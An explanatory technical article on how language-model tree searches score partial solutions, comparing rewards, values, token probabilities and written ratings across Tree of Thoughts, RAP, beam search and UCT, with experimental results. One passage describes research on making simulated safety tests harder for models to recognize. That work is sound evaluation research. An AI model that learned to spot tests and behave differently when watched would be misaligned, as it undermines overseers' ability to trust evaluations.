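### Correct so far or likely to succeed

In the Game of 24, a more extreme example, the player must make 24 from four numbers with the four arithmetic operations, using each number once. With 1, 1, 1 and 8, the player could start with 1 + 1 = 2, which leaves 1, 2 and 8, and (1 + 2) × 8 = 24. Starting with 8 ÷ 1 = 8 instead leaves 1, 1 and 8, which cannot make 24. Both steps are correct arithmetic, so a perfect judge of correctness would score them equally, even though the second deserves a zero for its chance of leading to 24.

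A wrong step can also have a reasonable chance of leading to the right answer. A model that writes 892 − 5 = 887 while working out 952 − 55 may check the result, find that 887 + 55 is 942, not 952, and correct itself.

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, call a score for correctness so far a reward and a score for prospects a value, as in reinforcement learning. The value of a partial solution $z$ to a problem $x$ is

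$$Q(z) = P(\text{the final answer is correct} \mid x, z)$$

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the ideal score for a search that picks one partial solution and returns a single completion of it. If the search collects several completed solutions and takes a vote, the ideal score also depends on the solutions already collected, since another vote for the leading answer may not change the result.

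The value depends on which model completes the solution. One can estimate it by having the model continue from $z$ many times. If 12 of 20 continuations reach the right answer, the estimate is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.11. A stronger model might succeed in 19 of 20 attempts from the same point.

Yu and colleagues avoid these repeated continuations during the search by training a separate scoring model. They label every partial solution in a finished attempt 1 if the attempt reached the right answer and 0 otherwise, and train the model to minimize the squared error. They prove that a partial solution's error-minimizing score is the share of attempts passing through it that succeed. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule for the same reason.

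Self-evaluation needs no such training, but the prompt then determines whether the model judges correctness or prospects.

### Three ways to score a step

Tree of Thoughts, a search method from 2023, has the model judge prospects. In the version for the Game of 24, the model sees the numbers that are left and writes "sure", "likely" or "impossible". The program collects three such replies $c_1, c_2, c_3$, turns each into a number and adds them up:

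$$V(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} m(c_k), \qquad m(\text{impossible}) = 0.001,\quad m(\text{likely}) = 1,\quad m(\text{sure}) = 20$$

Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a tutorial based on the original code, gives these numbers and calls them ad hoc. After each step, the program keeps the five partial solutions with the highest totals.

The three classes are not probabilities. "Sure" means that the numbers can make 24, whether or not this model will find out how. "Likely" means that the model has not found a way but the numbers are a reasonable size. A worked example in the prompt labels 5, 6 and 6 "likely" after two failed attempts, although 5 × 6 − 6 = 24.

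Adding up the replies makes the choice of numbers important. A Game of 24 prompt in *interwhen* (2026) gives the same three classes the values 1, 7 and 9, and Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, uses 0, 1 and 2 as an example. The table adds up two sets of replies under each scheme:

| Three replies | 0.001, 1, 20 | 1, 7, 9 | 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "sure", two "impossible" | 20.002 | 11 | 2 |
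| Three "likely" | 3 | 21 | 3 |

All three schemes put the classes in the same order, but the first ranks the candidate with contradictory replies above the one with three "likely" replies, and the other two rank it below.

RAP, short for Reasoning via Planning, mostly judges the current step. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, describe a solution as a series of actions and states. In a math problem, an action $a$ is a sub-question, and the state $s$ contains what the model has worked out so far. Two of the rewards are token scores:

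$$r_1(s,a) = \log p(a \mid s), \qquad r_2(s,a) = p(\text{“Yes”} \mid s, a, \text{“Is this reasoning step correct?”})$$

One of RAP's scores is the logarithm of the candidate likelihood, and another is a verdict probability. RAP can also use agreement among sampled answers to a sub-question, or a task-specific rule, such as counting how many of the goal's conditions a plan already meets.

RAP looks ahead by having the model play out the rest of the solution and passing the later rewards back to the earlier steps. Yu and colleagues therefore list RAP under both rewards and values. But when the rewards come from self-evaluation, the model also scores the steps it has played out, so the result estimates how highly the model will rate its own later work rather than how often it will be right.

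Combining the two rewards requires a common scale. The log-likelihoods of two steps can easily differ by 4, while their probabilities of "Yes" can differ by at most 1, so if the rewards were simply added, likelihood would usually determine which step scored higher. Hao and colleagues also found likelihood less reliable when the goal was still many steps away, so one fixed weight may not suit every step of a solution.

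Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, multiply the two kinds of token score instead. Beam search extends several partial solutions at a time and keeps a fixed number of them after each step. The score of a solution with steps $s_1$ to $s_T$ is

$$E(s_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid x, s_{1:t-1})^{\lambda}\; C(s_t)^{1-\lambda}$$

Here $P$ is the likelihood of the step, and $C$ is the probability the model gives to the option marking the step as correct in a multiple-choice question. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The score depends only on $P$ when $\lambda$ is 1 and only on $C$ when $\lambda$ is 0.

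In the subtraction example from the first section, the right step had a verdict probability of 0.91 and the wrong one 0.73. Suppose the wrong step has more common wording, so its likelihood is 0.04 and the right step's is 0.02. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the wrong step scores 0.171 and the right step 0.135. The right step scores higher only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.24. At $\lambda = 0.2$, for example, it scores 0.424 and the wrong step 0.408.

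The best weight also depends on step length, because likelihood is a product over tokens. If tokens typically have a probability of 0.95 in one step and 0.93 in another, the steps' likelihoods differ by a factor of 1.2 over 10 tokens and 2.9 over 50. A weight that works for short steps can therefore let likelihood dominate for long ones.

Yu and colleagues classify this method as reward-based because the verdict covers only the steps already written. Even with accurate verdicts, the method would have to choose between the two opening moves in the Game of 24 by their likelihood alone.

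### Which rules need more than an order

What a score has to provide depends on what the search does with it.

| Selection rule | What the scores must provide |
|---|---|
| Keep the best few candidates from one parent | The right order among those candidates |
| Keep the best few from a whole level | The right order across different parents |
| Keep everything above a threshold | The same meaning on every problem |
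| Average or add repeated scores | Meaningful distances between scores |
| Multiply scores over several steps | Meaningful ratios between scores |
| Continue from the best partial solution at any depth | The same meaning at every depth |

An overconfident scorer can work well for the first rule, as it can for picking the best of several finished answers. Hariri and colleagues conclude that, for dropping candidates, ranking them correctly within one problem often matters more than calibration across problems.

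Some scorers fail the second rule. For creative writing, Tree of Thoughts has the model vote for the best of several plans. Sharon notes that these votes rank only the candidates the model compared. Four out of five votes for a plan with weak competitors may be weaker evidence of quality than two votes for a plan with strong ones, so a program can't use the counts to rank plans from different parents.

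The effect of a threshold depends on the actual values of the scores. In the tutorial's depth-first version of Tree of Thoughts, which follows one path at a time and backs up when it gets stuck, the program abandons any partial solution with a total below 3. Three "likely" replies are just enough to pass, and a single "sure" is also enough. Under the values 1, 7 and 9, three "impossible" replies would also add up to 3, so the same threshold would never drop anything. Sharon warns that poorly calibrated scores in general can cause this problem. A threshold that is too high does more damage, because it can remove every candidate.

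When a search multiplies step scores, a small calibration error can change which path it picks. Suppose path A has two steps, each with a 0.90 chance of being correct if any earlier step is correct, and the same chances for path B's steps are 0.99 and 0.80. The products are 0.81 for A and 0.79 for B, so A is better. If a scorer gives B's second step 0.85 instead of 0.80, it still ranks the four steps correctly, but B's product rises to 0.84 and the search picks B.

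Products can also mislead a search when partial solutions differ in length. Three steps at 0.90 give 0.73 and eight steps at 0.95 give 0.66, so a search that always continues from the highest score would return to the shorter path. But if both solutions need eight steps and the shorter one continues at 0.90 per step, its product will end at 0.43. The product covers only the risk in the steps already taken, whereas a value also includes the steps still to come, so it can be compared at any depth. Beam search mostly avoids this problem because its competing paths usually have the same number of steps.

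*TREETHINK*, a search library (Akbudak, Ulusan and colleagues, 2026), also adjusts likelihoods, dividing the summed log-probabilities by $L^\alpha$, where $L$ is the depth. A larger $\alpha$ makes the search favor longer paths, but the division does not turn the score into a probability of success.

Random selection also depends on the scale of the scores. Xie and colleagues' method can draw the surviving candidates at random, with weights proportional to $e^{E/\tau}$, where $E$ is the product of a candidate's step scores and the temperature $\tau$ controls the randomness. With $\tau = 0.1$, first-step scores of 0.171 and 0.135 give the better candidate odds of 1.43 to 1 in a single draw. If every later step gets the same scores, the products after six steps are about 0.000025 and 0.000006. One is still four times the other, but the odds depend on their difference, which is so small that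 the two candidates are almost equally likely to be drawn. Xie and colleagues lower $\tau$ at each step, but in this example even halving it each time would leave the odds at 1.006 to 1.

### Ratings against the exploration bonus

RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a path from the first step, extends it and updates the scores along it. To choose the next step, it applies a rule known as UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

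$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{n(s,a)}} \,\right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate for step $a$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the parent, and $n(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the step. The second term is a bonus for steps the search has rarely tried, and the exploration constant $w$ sets its size.

Suppose $w = 1$ and the parent has had 20 visits. The bonus is 0.774 for a step with 5 visits and 0.707 for a step with 6, a difference of 0.067. If a model's ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1, all lie between 0.90 and 0.95, they differ by at most 0.05, which is less than the difference in bonus. A step rated 0.90 with 5 visits gets a total of 1.674 and a step rated 0.95 with 6 visits gets 1.657, so the search visits the lower-rated step next.

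With just those two steps to choose from, the search would split 20 visits about 11 to 9, even if the ratings ranked every step correctly. Reducing $w$ to 0.1 would give the better-rated step 16 or 17 of the visits. Multiplying the spread of the ratings by ten would have the same effect, because only the ratio of $w$ to the spread matters. Adding the same amount to every rating would change nothing.

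The constant therefore has to suit the scorer. TREETHINK can combine UCT with any of several scorers, including the summed log-probability of a step and a judge model's rating on a scale such as 0 to 20, rescaled to 0 to 1. One point on the 0-to-20 scale becomes 0.05 after rescaling, while log-probabilities can differ by several units. With the same constant, the search could spread its visits almost evenly under the ratings and hardly explore at all under the log-probabilities.

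### Eight choices without a second chance

A search that permanently discards candidates has to be right many times in a row. Suppose a problem takes eight steps, with two candidates at each step, only one of which leads to the answer. The search keeps one candidate each time and never goes back. If it chooses correctly with probability $p$ at each step, and the choices are independent, it keeps the right path with probability $p^8$.

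Take a scorer that ties on 35% of pairs, about the rate of Llama-3.1-8B's most likely ratings on RewardBench, and is right on 80% of the rest. If the program breaks ties at random, the probability of a correct choice is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 + 0.35 \times 0.50 = 0.695$$

and $0.695^8$ is only 0.054. The table shows what several improvements would achieve:

| Scorer | Correct at each step | Right path after eight steps |
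|---|---|---|
| Ties broken at random | 69.5% | 5.4% |
| Ties broken with 65% accuracy | 74.75% | 9.7% |
| Ties broken at random, but 90% right on other pairs | 76% | 11.1% |
| Ties always broken correctly | 87% | 32.8% |

A modest tie-breaker, perhaps from an expected rating, nearly doubles the share of successful runs, but more than 90% still fail. To have a 50% chance of keeping the right path, the search would have to choose correctly 91.7% of the time at each step.

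Real choices are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem will tend to misjudge every step of it. Suppose the scorer is right 89% of the time on half the problems and 50% of the time on the other half. The average is still 69.5%, but the search now keeps the right path in 39% of runs on the first half and 0.4% on the second, or about 20% overall. The average accuracy per step is therefore not enough to predict how often a search will succeed.

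Programs often don't break ties at random either. When the tutorial's program searches for a way to make 24 from 1, 1, 1 and 8, the model proposes seven first steps. Two get high totals and the other five tie at 0.003. The program keeps five candidates, so it fills the last three places with the tied steps that come first in the list. This does no harm here because all five tied steps are dead ends. If the model had wrongly rated a good step as impossible, the step's position in the list would have decided whether the program kept it.

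A search that keeps more candidates is less likely to drop the right path because of a bad score. But once it has dropped every partial solution that leads to a correct answer, further computation cannot recover one, as Hariri and colleagues point out. UCT is less risky because a low score only delays further visits to a path, and the path's exploration bonus keeps growing until the search returns to it.

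### The best of many noisy scores

Picking the highest-scoring candidate tends to select one whose score is too high. Suppose 16 candidates all have a true value of 0.60, and the scorer adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest score will average about 0.78.

Scoring errors do more harm when the candidates' true values differ. Suppose a good candidate has a true value of 0.70 and is scored exactly right. Its competitors all have a true value of 0.50, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. Each weak candidate then has a 9% chance of scoring above 0.70. The chance that at least one outscores the good candidate is 32% with four weak candidates and 78% with sixteen.

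Generating more candidates helps only if it adds enough good ones to make up for the additional ones that are scored too high. Hariri and colleagues describe the same risk for any rule that picks the highest-scoring candidate. This is probably why accuracy fell when Kang and colleagues chose answers by average self-certainty.

A tree search repeats this selection at every level and may also use a maximum to pass scores back toward the first step. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that pass back either the maximum or an average. With a maximum, one overrated step deep in the tree can inflate the scores of all the steps above it. An average dilutes that error, but it also lowers the score of a step with one good continuation and many bad ones. In the tutorial's run, the step that leaves 1, 2 and 8 has seven continuations. One scores 60 and the other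 six score 0.003 each, so the average is 8.6, although the step leads directly to a solution.

For programming, Wei and colleagues list the maximum as the usual choice, because running tests gives reliable scores. For mathematics, they list averages and sums.

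## What experiments with self-guided search have found

The first experiments with self-guided search, in 2023, reported large gains over a single attempt at each problem. A single attempt is easy to beat, because a search may use a hundred times as much computation. In later experiments that compared search with simpler ways of using the same scores, the gains depended heavily on the scores' accuracy.

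### Early gains and what they cost

Xie and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex solve math problems by writing short Python programs. Their beam search scored each line by its likelihood and by the probability Codex gave to the line being correct. On GSM8K, the search raised accuracy from 72.0% for one ordinary program to 80.2%, but it used about 27,700 tokens per problem instead of 300. A majority vote over sampled programs reached about the same accuracy, 80.4%, with 7,400 tokens. Keeping several solutions from the search and taking a vote among them raised accuracy to 85.5% but used 550,000 tokens. The paper doesn't report a majority vote of that size for comparison.

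A fairer test used Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and gave both methods about the same number of tokens. Guided search beat the majority vote by 0.8 to 5.9 percentage points on all five sets of math problems, but did 0.4 points worse on two sets of commonsense questions. It may have helped only on math because the scores there differed clearly between right and wrong solutions, while on commonsense questions they hardly differed.

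Xie and colleagues also report that the search helps more with long solutions. On GSM8K it raised accuracy by 5.5 points on solutions with fewer than seven steps and by 9.8 points on those with nine or more. But the long problems had more errors to begin with, and the search removed a similar share of the errors in both groups, 39% on the short problems and 36% on the long ones.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 hard Game of 24 problems. A single step-by-step attempt succeeded 4% of the time. A search in which GPT-4 proposed and judged each step solved 45% of the games when it kept one partial solution after each step and 74% when it kept five. Extra sampling alone does not explain the 74%, because 100 step-by-step attempts per game produced at least one correct answer in only 49% of the games. About 60% of those attempts had already failed after the first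 step, so dropping bad first steps could help a lot. With GPT-3.5 proposing and judging the steps, the search solved only 19% of the games. The gain was also much smaller on problems that GPT-4 could already solve. On GSM8K, a simple version that voted among five strategies and then among five solutions raised accuracy from 86% to 90%.

The same paper tested what happens when a search acts on wrong judgments. In small crosswords, the program filled in one word at a time and pruned a branch if GPT-4 judged that some remaining clue had no possible answer. It solved 4 of 20 puzzles, compared with 1 of 20 without this pruning. But GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct words because they were rare, such as "agend", which it took for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search reached the correct solution in four puzzles, three of which the normal version could not solve. It returned only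 one of the four solutions because the program always output the deepest grid it had reached, even if that was not the best one.

### Changing only the score

These comparisons change the search, the number of samples and the score at once, so they can't show how much the score contributes. Few of the experiments in this section change the score alone, and none compares a written rating with a token score on the same reasoning steps.

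Hao and colleagues tested their tree search, RAP, on tasks including Blocksworld, in which the model plans how to restack blocks into a given arrangement. They ran the search with different combinations of three scores: the probability the model gave to a move, the probability it gave to judging the move good, and the number of goal conditions completed.

| Scores used | Problems solved |
|---|---|
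| Likelihood, rule and verdict | 91% |
| Likelihood and rule | 88% |
| Likelihood alone | 46% |
| Rule alone | 21% |
| Verdict alone | 14% |
| None | 2% |

All six percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 57, the number of four-step problems in the test. If the table covers those problems, adding the verdict to the other two scores solved two more of them. The gap between likelihood alone (26 problems) and verdict alone (8) is harder to attribute to chance.

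On 300 GSM8K problems, the order was different. Hao and colleagues used agreement among sampled answers to each sub-question as the basic score, then added either likelihood or a verdict on whether the sub-question was useful.

| Scores used | One search iteration | Ten iterations | Ten iterations, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 35.0% | 44.7% | 49.0% |
| Agreement and likelihood | 37.3% | 42.3% | 44.3% |
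| Agreement and verdict | 41.0% | 45.0% | 50.3% |

Using the verdict added 18 correct answers out of 300 with one iteration but only one with ten iterations, perhaps because a longer search can recover from a poor first choice. Using likelihood helped a little at first and then made results worse.

Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of step being scored. A Blocksworld move is a short phrase in a fixed form, so its likelihood depends mostly on which move it is, whereas a math step is a free sentence whose likelihood is also affected by unimportant words. Judging a Blocksworld move requires thinking several moves ahead, while an error in a calculation is often visible in the step itself. This fits their results on a set of logic puzzles, where each step applies one rule to one fact. A search guided by the verdict alone raised the share of fully correct proofs from 64.8%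 to 78.8%, although the baseline was a single attempt rather than a search guided by another score.

Guided beam search reached 80.2% accuracy on GSM8K with the combined score, 77.1% with likelihood alone and 74.5% with the verdict alone. The last two figures may be swapped, because the paper's main formula and its text differ on which score $\lambda$ weights, but the appendix matches the text. If the text is right, the result is surprising, because Xie and colleagues also found that the verdict separated right solutions from wrong ones better than likelihood did. A score that works well on finished solutions may therefore not be the best for choosing the next step. In their examples, the verdict was also lower for lines with poorly chosen variable names, though the names don't affect the answer.

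### How accurate a scorer has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, held the scorer fixed and changed how the program used it. CodeLlama 13B wrote all the programs. It turned questions into database queries, for 400 questions from a set called Spider and 300 from a harder one called Bird, and solved 500 GSM8K problems in Python. They compared three methods:

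- Re-ranking samples five complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.
- Iterative correction has the model revise its best program, for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search builds the program one line or clause at a time, always extending the partial program with the highest score.

To score a new step, the tree search has the model finish the program several times, scores the finished programs, and gives the step the highest score. Scoring unfinished programs directly would have been much faster, but in early trials the models had trouble judging them.

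Chen and colleagues first used simulated scorers, which had access to the correct results. A scorer with accuracy $\tau$ returns the true score $s$ with probability $\tau$, and otherwise returns the opposite, $1-s$. Re-ranking improved steadily as $\tau$ rose. When accuracy was 80% or less, tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction on all three sets. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to beat both. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the scorer was perfect.

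The tree search needs such an accurate scorer partly because it takes a maximum over five programs for every new step, while re-ranking does so only once. Suppose a step is a dead end, so that all five of its completions are wrong and have a true score of 0. At $\tau = 0.8$, the chance that at least one of them gets a score of 1 is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. At $\tau = 0.9$ it is still 41%.

The 90% threshold may not apply to scorers whose errors differ from those of the simulated one. On GSM8K, where the true score is either 0 or 1, a simulated scorer with $\tau = 0.9$ ranks a right program above a wrong one 81% of the time, ties them 18% of the time and ranks the wrong one higher 1% of the time. Counting each tie as half correct gives 90%. A real model with the same pairwise accuracy but few ties would rank the wrong program higher in nearly 10% of pairs. Its mistakes would also follow patterns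 instead of being random like the simulated scorer's.

Even with a perfect scorer, tree search answered only 29.3% of the questions on Bird, compared with 32.7% for iterative correction, a difference that could be chance. Chen and colleagues examined the 25 questions that iterative correction got right and tree search got wrong. In 12 of them, several partial queries had equal scores and the search continued from a wrong one. Such ties are common early in the search because every partial query scores 0 until the model happens to complete one correctly. The result shows how much ties can harm a search when the scores are otherwise perfect, but not how often a model's own probabilities tie, because no language model produced these scores.

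### Real scorers in the same searches

The real scorers were language models, and each program's score was its verdict probability. The table shows how often a correct program scored higher than a wrong one.

| Judge | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 54.0% | 44.6% | 48.6% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| CodeLlama 13B, trained to judge | 69.7% | 62.1% | not tested |
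| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

The two untrained CodeLlama judges also had identical results on all three sets when their scores were reduced to accept or reject. This suggests that each judge gave nearly every program the same verdict. The larger judge's probabilities still carried some information about which program was better, but a search that drops candidates below a fixed threshold would have lost it.

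GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K was the only judge with accuracy above 90%, and Chen and colleagues did not use it in the searches because of its cost. They therefore never tested their prediction that a real scorer this accurate would make tree search worthwhile.

Running the programs improved the other judges. In half of the 50 errors checked on Bird, CodeLlama 13B had preferred a query that could not run. Giving such programs a score of 0 raised its pairwise accuracy on Bird from 49.4% to 78.8%, and also adding the programs' results to the prompt raised it to 79.6%. On GSM8K, the two changes together raised it only from 62.2% to 70.6%, because a Python program with faulty reasoning usually still runs.

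The next table shows the share of questions each complete system answered correctly. Greedy decoding, which uses no search, scored 62.3% on Spider and 39.4% on GSM8K. Tree search was so slow that it was tested on only 100 of the GSM8K problems.

| Scorer | Spider: re-ranking | Correction | Tree search | GSM8K: re-ranking | Correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 57.5% | 51.7% | 55.5% | 39.7% | 10.2% | 41.0% |
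| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.3% | 52.7% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| CodeLlama 13B, programs run | 65.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% | 42.8% | 42.2% | 46.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, programs run | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Perfect scorer | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.0% |

Only the CodeLlama rows are strictly self-evaluation, because CodeLlama 13B wrote the programs. When it judged them without running them, every method did worse on Spider than greedy decoding. No real scorer gave tree search or iterative correction a statistically significant advantage over re-ranking on any of the three sets. This includes GPT-3.5 Turbo with program results on Spider, where its pairwise accuracy was 90.0%. Chen and colleagues had measured that accuracy on a fixed collection of programs, not on the new ones that a search keeps producing.

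The drop in iterative correction's accuracy to 10.2% on GSM8K is an extreme example. When asked to fix a program, CodeLlama often copied it and added explanations in ordinary language. The explanations repeated words from the problem, which raised the probability of "Yes", but they also stopped the program from running. The search then selected the broken version over the working one. Checking that each program runs brought accuracy back to 42.2%.

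The best scorer on Spider was a CodeLlama judge trained for the task and given the results of running each query. With this judge, re-ranking correctly answered 37 questions that iterative correction got wrong. In 29 of these, the judge had scored a wrong query above a right one, and in 15 of those 29, iterative correction had found the right query and then replaced it with a wrong one. The remaining failures occurred because the search ended before it found a correct query. A longer search might find more correct queries, but it would also produce more wrong ones that the judge could score too highly.

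Tree search took about 296 seconds per question on Bird with CodeLlama as the judge, compared with 17 seconds for re-ranking. These results cover only one kind of tree search, and the accuracies are out of date because they come from models released by 2023. The comparison with re-ranking is still useful because both methods use the same scorer, so it shows what the search itself adds.

### Judging alternative steps together

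Tree search can work better with more recent models, particularly when they can see the result of each step. *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) applied it to OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a system setting. At each point the model proposes up to five actions, the program carries them out, and the same model rates them from −1 to 1 after seeing the resulting screens. It rates all the actions in one request so that it can compare them directly.

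With GPT-5 mini, this search completed 64.3% of the tasks when the model rated the possible actions together and 58.0% when it rated each one separately. The two versions were otherwise identical and both used written ratings, so the comparison tests only how the ratings were requested. Rating actions together probably helped because it forces the model to use one scale, whereas separate ratings of similar actions often tie or shift between requests.

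The benchmark has about 361 tasks, so the difference is about 23 tasks, and the paper reports no repeated runs. In another of its comparisons, which gives an idea of how much results can vary, the search solved 56 tasks that a simpler system called Agent S3 had failed, but the totals imply that it also failed about 20 that Agent S3 had solved. The advantage of joint rating is therefore plausible but not precisely measured.

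Joint ratings, like votes, may not be comparable between steps with different parents, but Tang and colleagues still pass the highest rating in each branch back up the tree. Replacing this maximum with an average reduced the success rate from 64.3% to 45.4%, a much larger effect than changing how the model rates the actions. They argue for the maximum because a task needs only one successful path. A maximum usually risks passing on overrated steps, but that risk should be smaller here because the model judges the visible result of each action.

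The search also beat Agent S3, which makes three complete attempts and picks the best, by 64.3% to 54.3% with the same model. But the search took longer, averaging 1,117 seconds per successful task compared with 313 seconds for Agent S3. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the search reached 77.3%, above the human success rate of about 72%.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing a written judgment against a token score, though on a different kind of task. Its goal is to make simulated safety tests harder for a model to recognize. One model proposes several versions of the next message in the test, and a second model judges which looks most like real use. In the main method, the judge compares two versions at a time and names the more realistic one. In the alternative, it classifies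 each version separately as a test or as real use, and the program picks the version with the highest probability of real use.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly, and they concentrated on the pairwise one because it does not require token probabilities. This is encouraging for users of commercial services that don't provide them. But the pairwise judge also had the advantage of seeing both versions together, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of doing without token probabilities. The test also measured realism rather than correctness, and the judge was usually not the model that had written the messages.

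### Searching on token confidence alone

A search can also do without evaluation requests and rely mainly on candidate likelihood. Ghasemabadi, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Gut*, tested this with small models. Their search starts 16 separate solutions. For each one it generates two versions of every step, keeps the one with the higher score and continues from there. A vote among the finished solutions, weighted by confidence, then decides the answer. The score of a step $s$ is

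$$r(s) = C(s) + 0.5\,N(s)$$

where $C$ is the geometric mean of the step's token probabilities and $N$ is the share of its tokens that are new to the solution. In one of their examples, Milo has six apples and gives one to Leah. The step that correctly leaves Milo with five has a confidence of 0.88, and the step that leaves him with six has 0.82. Such small differences mean that the novelty term can easily decide the choice: here, a 13-point advantage in new tokens would be enough to reverse it.

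In one experiment, Ghasemabadi and colleagues changed only what guides the search. They used a math model with 1.5 billion parameters and no extra training, and compared this score with three process reward models, which are separate models trained to score reasoning steps. The table shows the results with 32 paths on 40 competition problems (AMC) and 500 problems from MATH.

| Score guiding the search | AMC | MATH | Minutes per question | GPU memory |
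|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 60.0% | 81.1% | 1.5 | 23 GB |
| RLHFlow Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 80.7% | 1.6 | 25 GB |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM 7B | 63.3% | 82.0% | 1.5 | 23 GB |
| Token confidence and novelty | 65.0% | 80.0% | 0.2 | 5 GB |

Token confidence came first on AMC, ahead of the best trained scorer by less than one problem, but last on MATH, where it trailed by ten problems. The savings in time and memory are much clearer than any difference in accuracy. The table does not include a search that picks steps at random, so it doesn't show how much any of the four scores helped. Random choices might do fairly well with only two versions of each step and a vote at the end.

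Search guided by a trained step scorer also may not be a strong baseline. Ghasemabadi and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which best-of-N, which samples $N$ complete solutions and picks one, outperformed this kind of search for reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1. They therefore used best-of-N with majority voting as their main baseline for these models.

Before that comparison, they trained the models to make confidence a better guide to correctness. The training reward depends on the confidence $C$ over the last steps of a solution:

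$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + C^4 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 1 - 10\,C^4 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

They describe this as calibration, but the reward does not favor accurate probabilities. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward at confidence $C$ is $1 + (11p - 10)\,C^4$. This is highest at full confidence when $p$ is above 10/11 (about 0.91) and at zero confidence when $p$ is lower. Unlike a Brier penalty, the reward therefore pushes confidence toward the extremes, but this may not matter for choosing between two steps.

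After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.88 for wrong solutions, but only from 0.97 to 0.95 for right ones. The table shows this model's results on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, averaged over four runs with 32 paths.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 52.2% |
| Search, no extra training | 54.5% |
| Search, trained with a reward for correct answers only | 54.9% |
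| Search, trained with the confidence reward | 58.9% |

Without training, the search beat the majority vote by less than one problem on average. Training added about 1.3 problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even the trained search did no better than the majority vote (71.7% against 72.2%). On three other sets of math problems, it was ahead by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The search used half as much memory for storing partial solutions, a practical advantage even at equal accuracy.

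Relying more heavily on the score made the results worse. With the total still at 32 paths, generating four versions of each step instead of two reduced accuracy on AIME from 58.9% to 47.0%, and generating eight reduced it to 44.0%, well below the majority vote. Ghasemabadi and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, since the search then starts only eight or four separate solutions. Because the scores are noisy, choosing among more of them also favors overrated steps, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. Increasing the weight on novelty from 0.5 to 1 reduced accuracy to 51.9%, while removing novelty reduced it by only 1.4 percentage points.

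They also tried the 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems, although its confidence training had used only math. A single attempt solved 16.9% of the problems, a search guided by the untrained confidence solved 16.5%, and a search guided by the trained confidence solved 20.1%. Part of that gain could come from the trained model writing better programs rather than from better choices between steps. Testing the trained model with a single attempt per problem would have shown whether it did.

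## Choosing, checking and correcting a scorer

Choosing a scorer involves finding out which numbers the model returns, picking a score that suits the decision, testing it on candidates from the search itself, and correcting any errors found in testing.

### Find out which numbers the model returns

Anyone running an open-weight model can compute every score described so far, including the likelihood of a text the model didn't write, and can also read its activations. Commercial services return less. In late 2026, access for some major models was as follows:

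| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Gemini 3.x | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |
| Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | No |

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow that setting, so developers can't get log-probabilities from them. For models that do allow it, turning reasoning off may make the judgments worse, so the model's verdict probabilities are worth comparing with the ratings it writes after reasoning.

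OpenAI's *Create chat completion* can return probabilities for up to 20 alternative tokens at each position, enough for a verdict or a single-digit rating. But it returns them only for the model's output, which rules out teacher forcing, where the model scores text supplied to it. A program can therefore save a step's likelihood as the model generates it, but can't compute the likelihood of a step written elsewhere.

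A search that relies on token probabilities can stop working without warning. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that the same request had worked until that day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities when 2.5 Flash still did, and was told that this is intended for all 3.x models. For models that still support log-probabilities, Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* gives a limit of 20 alternatives, the same as OpenAI's.

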